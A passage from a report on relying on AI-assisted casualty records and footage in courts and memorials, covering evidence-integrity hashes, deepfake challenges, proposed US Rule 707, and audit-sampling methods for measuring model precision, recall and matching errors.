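- a hash value, which is a short code calculated from the file

Changing even one pixel of an image almost always produces a completely different hash. If the hash at trial matches the one from the day of collection, the saved file has not changed since then. A match does not show whether the file was already fake or altered when it was collected, so the Protocol also recommends examining its source, technical features and content.

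These requirements work better for video than for the output of a language model. A hash can show whether an AI-made transcript was later changed, but a reviewer also needs the recording, the instructions given to the model and the model version to find out how a wrong name got into the transcript. The Protocol predates the general use of language models and has no detailed procedure for them.

### Claims that evidence is fake

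Judges dealt with allegations of forgery long before image generators existed. In *How courts deal with deepfakes and AI?* (2026), the law professor Yvonne McDermott Rees says manipulated evidence is "not a new phenomenon". She and Anne Hausknecht, a doctoral candidate, work on the TRUE project, which studies how deepfakes affect trust in footage that ordinary people record.

In the trial of the six Serbian and Yugoslav officials, lawyers challenged the authenticity of what the judges called a surprising number of documents. When the dispute was over handwritten notes of meetings between politicians and senior officers, the judges called Milan Đaković, who had written them. In another dispute, about documents allegedly inserted into army archives, they heard a handwriting expert. Both methods test where a document came from without relying on whether it looks genuine.

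An American judge responded similarly to a vague claim about deepfakes. In a 2023 lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers declined to confirm that Elon Musk had made certain recorded remarks, saying that public figures are often targets of deepfakes. The judge found this troubling and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath. A court can do this only when the speaker is alive and within its reach. Many people who film killings in a war are dead, in hiding or unknown, so their footage is easier to dismiss.

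No international court appears to have ruled yet on a challenge to AI-processed casualty records or footage. The closest well-known example is a murder trial in Washington State. In 2024 the defence of Joshua Puloka, accused of fatally shooting three people outside a bar, offered a phone video that an editor had sharpened with AI software. Prosecutors objected that the program had added detail the camera never recorded. The judge excluded the sharpened version because forensic video analysts did not accept the technique, but the original remained available.

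The ruling would be a sensible model for war footage, where a sharpened image of a face or body-bag number may help an investigator decide where to look but shouldn't serve as evidence. The same approach is harder to apply to speech recognition, because judges who don't speak the witness's language can't work from the recording alone and need someone to vouch for the transcript.

### Rule 707 and machine-made conclusions

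Lawyers have debated proposed Rule 707 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence more than any other proposal. It would apply when a party offers a machine's output without an expert witness. Law360 reports that if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony coming from a person, the output would have to satisfy the tests in Rule 702, the existing rule on experts. Broadly, the evidence must help the court, rest on enough data, and come from reliable methods that were reliably applied. The output of basic scientific instruments would be exempt.

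According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8 to 1 in May 2025, with the Justice Department opposed, to publish draft Rule 707 for public comment until 16 February 2026. The committee discussed the comments on 7 May 2026 and decided not to move the rule forward. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that no version can now take effect for more than three years. According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the committee planned a small conference in the fall of 2026 to discuss a draft. American federal courts still have no special rule for machine-generated evidence.

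The American Bar Association calls the rule redundant, because the existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis. Another worry is that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert who can be questioned. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replies in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* that "the status quo already allows this". She suggests that the rule cover "computer-generated conclusions", a more precise term than "machine-generated evidence".

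Roth seems right that there is a gap, but Rule 707 would rarely affect casualty statistics. The rule applies only when no expert testifies, and a party that offers an estimate of war deaths will nearly always call a statistician. If a language model had extracted or matched the names behind the estimate, the statistician would have to defend the model's output under the ordinary rules. A statistician who had never measured the model's errors could be in a weaker position than Ball was in The Hague, because Ball could at least explain each step.

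The committee has also considered a separate rule for deepfakes, which it is keeping in reserve. Under the draft, a party challenging an item would first have to give the judge enough evidence for a jury to find that AI had fabricated or altered it. The party offering the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. Requiring the challenger to produce evidence first would be useful in atrocity cases, because a defendant could not cast doubt on genuine footage merely by calling it a deepfake.

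### AI in the search for the missing

Prosecutors already use AI to sort material that may be used in court. In 2023 the ICC prosecutor's office opened an online portal for submitting evidence and announced tools for translating documents, searching video and identifying faces. A judge may never learn that a model helped find a video, and usually doesn't need to, since lawyers can test the video itself. The defence has more reason to ask what the search left out, because the prosecutor must also disclose evidence that favours the accused.

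In Mexico, HRDAG worked with the group Data Cívica and the Universidad Iberoamericana on a model that was trained on municipalities where people had already found hidden graves and predicted which others were likely to have them. People looking for the missing can often check such predictions by searching those places, but a model trained on known graves may overlook areas where nobody has dared to search or report.

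Bouchebel writes in *The room she kept ready, and the promises of AI* (2026) that transitional justice organisations, which deal with the legacy of mass abuses, increasingly use AI, but that so far it has produced more questions than effective results and support for victims. When a model matches two names, the family has only a lead, whereas the Srebrenica identifications relied on DNA.

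## Checks to require before AI-assisted records are relied on

Courts, commissions and families can't inspect a model's reasoning, but they can ask the people who used it how often it was wrong, for which victims, and how they know. How good the answers need to be depends on how the records will be used. A wrong match in an investigation wastes an afternoon, but one on a memorial can remove a dead person's name.

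### What recorders already have to do

Several of the necessary checks are older than language models. Under the 2016 Standards for Casualty Recording, recorders should store every relevant document, enter data by a fixed procedure, and consider having several staff members review each other's work before they confirm a death. If they change a definition during a war, they should publish the reason and the exact date. They must also publish their methodology. Every Casualty Counts' *Having a transparent methodology* explains that this covers the sources, how recorders collect and evaluate information, corroboration and quality control. (Every Casualty Counts is the current name of Every Casualty Worldwide.)

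OHCHR asks recorders to store the sources, the level of verification and the informed consent behind each entry, and to explain the strengths and weaknesses of the data they publish. It also suggests a pilot phase in which the team keeps the data internal while it works out its methods. Such a phase would suit a new AI system.

Recorders follow these rules unevenly. Brealey found that all four organisations stored every relevant document, but only two published their full methodology, and one reviewed incidents only after publishing them.

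Neither set of rules explains how to measure a program's errors. Every Casualty Counts' *Ten years of the Standards for Casualty Recording* (2026) promises practical tools for recorders in active conflicts but doesn't mention AI. The checks in the table that go beyond the existing rules are therefore inferred from the errors models make and from ordinary survey statistics.

| Check | Main error it catches | Basis |
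|---|---|---|
| Keep originals and link every field to its source passage | Invented or altered names, dates and numbers | Existing rules on storing documents; the link for each field is an addition |
| Log the model, version, prompt and output | Trends caused by a change of model | Extends the rule on dating changes of definition |
| Have people check random samples by language, region, sex and period | Errors concentrated in one group | Inferred |
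| Report precision and recall with intervals | Missed deaths as well as wrong entries | Inferred |
| Repeat the work with a second model and with none | Results that depend on one program | Inferred |
| Publish the estimate across the plausible range of errors | False certainty about a total | Extends OHCHR's rule on caveats |

### Originals and logs

Linking a field to its source means storing the exact words it came from, with their page and line or their time in a recording, so that a reviewer can compare the two in seconds. HRDAG checks that an extracted name occurs in the document, but this won't catch a father's name entered as the victim's, because both names are on the page. Before a record enters a casualty list, someone should look for the source of any field that has no matching passage.

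The log should include the exact model version, the full instructions, the settings, the date and the raw output. It should also include the attempts that the team discarded. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) shows why these matter.

They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 models, producing 13 million labels. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are further to the right on economics than another's, and compared the results with those from human labels. "Hacking" here means choosing a model or prompt that leads to a wrong conclusion, deliberately or not.

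Producing a false result on purpose proved very easy. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. For 98.1% of the real differences, at least one combination hid the difference, and for 68.3%, at least one reversed it. Two organisations could therefore run sensible-looking prompts over the same newspapers and publish opposite claims about which army killed more civilians. Baumann and colleagues recommend fixing the model, prompt and settings before the analysis and reporting every combination tried. A casualty recorder could do this in a dated file that nobody edits afterwards.

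### How many records to check

An audit sample is a random sample of a program's decisions that people check. Suppose reviewers compare 300 randomly chosen records with their sources and find no errors. If 1% of all the records were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%, so the reviewers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. When a sample has no errors, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of records checked, so 30 correct records show only that the rate is below about 10%.

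Reviewers will usually find some errors. If 15 of the 300 records they check are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%. They should check records that nobody used to write the prompt or set a cut-off, because a program will do better on the records it was tuned on than on others.

A single random sample of the whole archive can miss a group of records that the model handles badly. Suppose an archive has 27,000 records in Arabic and 3,000 in Kurdish. A random sample of 300 will include only about 30 Kurdish records. If reviewers instead check 300 in each language and find 6 errors in Arabic and 45 in Kurdish, the error rates are 2% and 15%. Those rates imply about 540 wrong records in Arabic and 450 in Kurdish, or 3.3% of the archive. Combining the two samples without weighting them would give 8.5%, because Kurdish records make up half of the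 sample but only a tenth of the archive.

Checking 300 records for every combination of characteristics isn't practical, because three languages, four regions, two sexes and three periods make 72 combinations, which would need 21,600 checks. A more realistic design takes 300 records from each region, 1,200 in all, chosen so that each language, sex and period also has at least 300. That leaves about 17 records per combination, so the audit could easily miss a problem confined to, say, women killed in one region during one siege. If errors seem to cluster somewhere, reviewers can check more records there.

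Checking records measures precision but not recall, because a death that the model missed has no record to check. To measure recall, reviewers have to read randomly chosen pages without seeing the model's output and list every death themselves. If they find 200 deaths and the model recorded 180 of them, estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 93% if the misses are independent. Often they aren't, because one problem can cause many misses. If all 20 missed deaths were on one badly scanned page, the sample contains only one such page, which is too few to estimate how common they are. Reviewers should therefore calculate the interval with pages, not deaths, as the sampling units.

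### Checking matches

Random sampling doesn't work for pairs of records because so few of them are true matches. If one pair in 20,000 is a match, as in the earlier example, a random sample of 300 pairs has a 98.5% chance of containing none. Marchant and Rubinstein (2017), in *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS*, note that it can take thousands of pairs to find one match and many tens of thousands before the estimates stabilize.

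Their solution is to group the pairs by the similarity score the program gave them, check more pairs from the most informative groups, and weight each result by the number of pairs it represents. The method also adjusts which pairs to check as the reviewers' answers come in. In their tests, on data with more than 3,000 non-matches for every match, reviewers had to check up to 83% fewer pairs than with other methods.

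The invented figures below show how the weighting works for two lists of 10,000 records. Reviewers check 1,000 pairs, most of them near the cut-off above which the program counts a pair as a match.

| Program's score | Pairs | Checked | True matches among those checked | Estimated true matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well above the cut-off | 4,500 | 150 | 147 | 4,410 |
| Just above | 600 | 300 | 225 | 450 |
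| Just below | 2,000 | 400 | 60 | 300 |
| Far below | 99,992,900 | 150 | 0 | 0 |

The program declared 5,100 matches, of which about 4,860 are true, so precision is 95%. There are an estimated 5,160 true matches in total, so recall is 94%. Without the weights, precision would appear to be only 83%, because reviewers deliberately checked a disproportionate number of doubtful pairs.

The last row is the weak point. If one in 100,000 of its pairs were a true match, there would be another 1,000 matches and recall would be only 79%, but checking 150 pairs would almost certainly find none of them. These matches involve records with a nickname and the wrong province, which look nothing like the victim's other records.

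Checkers can find some missed matches by starting from people instead of pairs of records. *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms* (Binette, York and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to do this, developed for PatentsView, a database that has to work out which American patents belong to the same inventor. Staff picked 100 inventors by drawing inventor records at random, then searched the whole database for each inventor's other patents. A casualty recorder could do the same with 100 random casualty records, searching every list by spelling, nickname, village and relatives. A person with five records is five times as likely to be drawn as a person with one, so the calculation has to give the person with five records a fifth of the weight.

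The search has to cover the whole database. In one experiment, Binette and colleagues tested a matching program whose true precision was 52%. When they calculated precision using only the records of a sample of people, the result was usually close to 100% and always above 80%. A small sample leaves out most people with similar names, so the program has few chances to confuse one person with another. If an audit included Hussein Kassem but not his brother Hassan, it could not detect that the program had merged them.

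A statistician can use the precision and recall from an audit to correct the overlap between lists and publish a range of estimates. In the earlier example with 320 declared matches, the corrected estimate was 1,000 deaths. If the audit shows only that precision is between 83% and 94% and recall between 90% and 98%, the estimate could be from about 900 to 1,110. This range is a little too wide, because precision and recall are unlikely to be at opposite ends of their ranges at the same time. It also leaves out the uncertainty about how the lists depend on each other, which may be much larger.

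### Correcting a total with a small sample

A small checked sample can also correct a total that rests on machine labels. Suppose a model labels 3,000 of 10,000 news reports as describing the killing of a civilian. Reviewers check 500 of the 10,000 reports, chosen at random, and find that the model wrongly applied the label to 35 and missed 10. It was right 91% of the time but counted 25 too many. Each checked report represents 20 in the full set, so the model's total is about 500 too high and the corrected total is about 2,500.

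The corrected total has a 95% interval of about 2,250 to 2,750. The reviewers' labels alone, which found 130 killings in 500 reports, would give 2,600 for the archive, with a wider interval of 2,225 to 2,975. Combining the labels with the model's output is more precise because the sample then has to estimate only the model's errors, and the model was right about most reports. The model's total of 3,000 is outside both intervals.

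This is a simple form of the method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) describe in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. The intervals are valid without assumptions about the model, and they get narrower as the model gets more accurate. With a poor model, the original method can give wider intervals than the human sample alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adjusting how much weight the model's labels get.

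*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) proposes design-based supervised learning, which applies the same kind of correction to comparisons between groups. The method also lets reviewers check some documents more often than others. If they check one in five Kurdish reports and one in fifty Arabic ones, each error they find counts five times in Kurdish and fifty times in Arabic. In one simulation with labels that were 90% accurate, uncorrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

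The method requires every document to have a known, nonzero chance of being selected for review. Reviewers who skip illegible scans break this rule. A team also breaks it by checking a sample in March and applying the correction to reports that arrive in June, so a continuing war requires new samples. The correction applies only to labels and does not account for duplicates, so ten reports may still describe one killing.

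Baumann and colleagues found that, without such a check, analysts who used machine labels in ordinary ways and with no intention to mislead reached wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses with the best models and 50% with the smallest. Choosing conclusions at random would have been wrong about 62% of the time. The errors were more often missed differences than false ones. Accurate labels didn't guarantee correct conclusions. On one task, a model with an F1 score of 93% still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

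The best models in that test were GPT-4o and others of similar age, so the 31% figure is probably too high for current models. Larger models did better, but the gains shrank as size increased, and prompt wording accounted for under 1% of the explained variation in errors. Waiting for better models is therefore a weak substitute for checking.

When there was no real difference, 100 human labels alone gave a false positive about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when analysts combined human and machine labels without correction. Correcting the combined labels also reduced false positives, but it missed real differences far more often, by up to 60 percentage points in some cases. A corrected analysis that finds no rise in killings after a ceasefire may have too few checked reports to detect one.

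A small group that wants only a total or a percentage may need people to read just a few hundred documents. But a casualty list still requires a person or a program to go through every document, because a sample would miss the dead named only in the unread ones.

### Running it again

Running a second model is an easy way to find records worth checking, since at least one model must be wrong wherever the two disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence, because speech recognisers often invent the same phrases and most detectors of AI-made images can accept the same fake. Baumann and colleagues recommend testing several models and prompts and publishing all the results, not only the preferred one.

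In an analysis without any model, people process one month or one district from the original documents, then compare their totals with the AI-assisted ones. This comparison will reveal a blind spot the models share, unless the people have it too. Similarly, running both matching methods on the same lists would have shown how much of the gap between the two conflicting estimates for Homs came from the matching.

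### Different uses, different thresholds

No authority has set error limits for AI-assisted casualty records. The minimums proposed below depend on how much harm an error does in each use and how easy it is to correct.

| Use | Minimum check | Doubtful matches |
|---|---|---|
| Lead for an investigator | Someone opens the original before acting on it | Keep them all |
| Memorial list | A person checks every name and every merge against the sources, and families can ask for corrections | List separately, with a note |
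| Published estimate | Audit samples by group, precision and recall with intervals, a second run | Calculate the total with and without them |
| Proof at trial | A person who can testify checks each relevant item, and the defence gets the originals and the log | Leave out unless other evidence settles them |

When AI is used to find leads, recall matters more than precision, because investigators can discard a false alarm but can't follow up something they never see. According to The African Mirror, Human Rights Watch used AI in a Burkina Faso investigation to find leads in thousands of hours of footage from the state broadcaster and from JNIM, an armed group linked to al-Qaeda. The software identified military units and named people present during particular attacks. Human Rights Watch (2026) also interviewed more than 450 people and examined satellite images and official documents. The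 model's output helped to identify commanders, but researchers combined it with survivors' testimony before attributing responsibility.

Someone has to check every name on a memorial, because even a 1% error rate in a list of 10,000 names could mean 100 people with the wrong name or date of death, and each of them may have a family looking for the entry. Forgione and Mahadinah (2026) argue in *Memorializing IHL violations in the age of AI* that AI can speed up documentation but can't replace human judgement, empathy and an understanding of the context.

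A memorial should also treat doubtful matches differently from a minimum count. Merging two records that may describe the same person, as HRDAG did for Sri Lanka, avoids overstating the count but can remove a real person from the memorial. A group that publishes both can keep the two entries, mark them as possibly the same person, and count them once in the total.

An estimate can tolerate more errors in individual records if the team has measured them and the published range allows for them. A 15% error rate that an audit has found and corrected does less damage than an unmeasured 3% rate in one of the groups the report compares.

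A criminal court has to decide about particular deaths, and an audit showing that 99% of records are correct doesn't show that the record of one named victim is correct. Prosecutors need the original document or recording, a hash saved at the time of collection, as the Berkeley Protocol recommends, and a witness who can explain where the material came from. The audit is useful when the prosecution relies on a pattern across thousands of deaths, because defence lawyers will ask about the error rate.

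### Objections

The most serious objection to these checks is cost. Dasylva and colleagues write that many studies cannot afford to check matches by hand, even when a statistical model does part of the work. Brealey found that in small teams one person often handles several stages of recording, so there may be nobody independent to review the results.

The checks take less time than it may seem, because the necessary sample hardly grows with the archive. If 300 sampled records are all correct, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1%, whether the archive holds 10,000 records or a million. At three minutes each, 300 checks take 15 hours and 1,200 take 60 hours. Searching every list for 100 people might take another 50 hours, at half an hour per person. Two small groups could audit each other's work if they trust each other with the names. A group without the time or money for any of this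 can still publish the names it has checked by hand and treat the rest as leads.

In the middle of a war, the hours an audit takes may be better spent recording new deaths, because a witness or a video may not be there next year. The audit can wait if the team has saved the originals and the log. Until it is done, the team shouldn't publish the unchecked records as a count.

A group that withholds data to protect witnesses should still be audited. OHCHR advises recorders to withhold information that could endanger people, even when the source has agreed to its release. An outside statistician can check a sample under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the error rates. Even those may need care, since a separate rate for a small village could reveal that somebody there talked. The group can also publish a hash of the complete list, which discloses no names but lets a court later confirm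 that nobody has changed the file.

Using an outside company's model also risks sharing testimony without consent. OHCHR requires consent for each specific use and sharing of the information a source provides, and a witness who agreed to help a rights group may not have agreed to have their testimony sent to a software company. Running a model on the group's own computers avoids this risk. Such models have sometimes found fewer names, as in HRDAG's New Orleans test, but an audit can measure the difference.

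Closed models can also change without notice or disappear, which may make it impossible to repeat the work years later at a trial. Keeping a copy of an open-weight model solves this, with some loss of accuracy. For closed models, the team has to rely on the saved output. The audit of that output still holds after the company retires the model, because the records and their errors don't change. A new version needs a new audit. The team should also run both versions on the same few hundred documents and publish the date of the change, as the Standards already require for a change of definition. Otherwise readers may mistake the effect of a better model for a rise in deaths.

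Reviewers may also accept the model's answers without question. Binette and colleagues had their staff start from the program's own grouping of each inventor's patents, remove mistakes and search for missing patents. Where the staff found no error, the team assumed the program was right, which it acknowledged might make the results look slightly too good. Reviewers of casualty records should instead read the source and write down their own answer before they see the model's.

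A team can also test its reviewers by planting errors. If it adds 20 deliberately wrong records to the sample and reviewers catch 16, they are finding about 80% of errors. If they find no other errors in 300 records, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.25%, rather than 1%. With only 20 planted records, the real share they catch could be anywhere from 58% to 92%. The planted records should exist only in a copy made for the audit, so that none end up on the real list.
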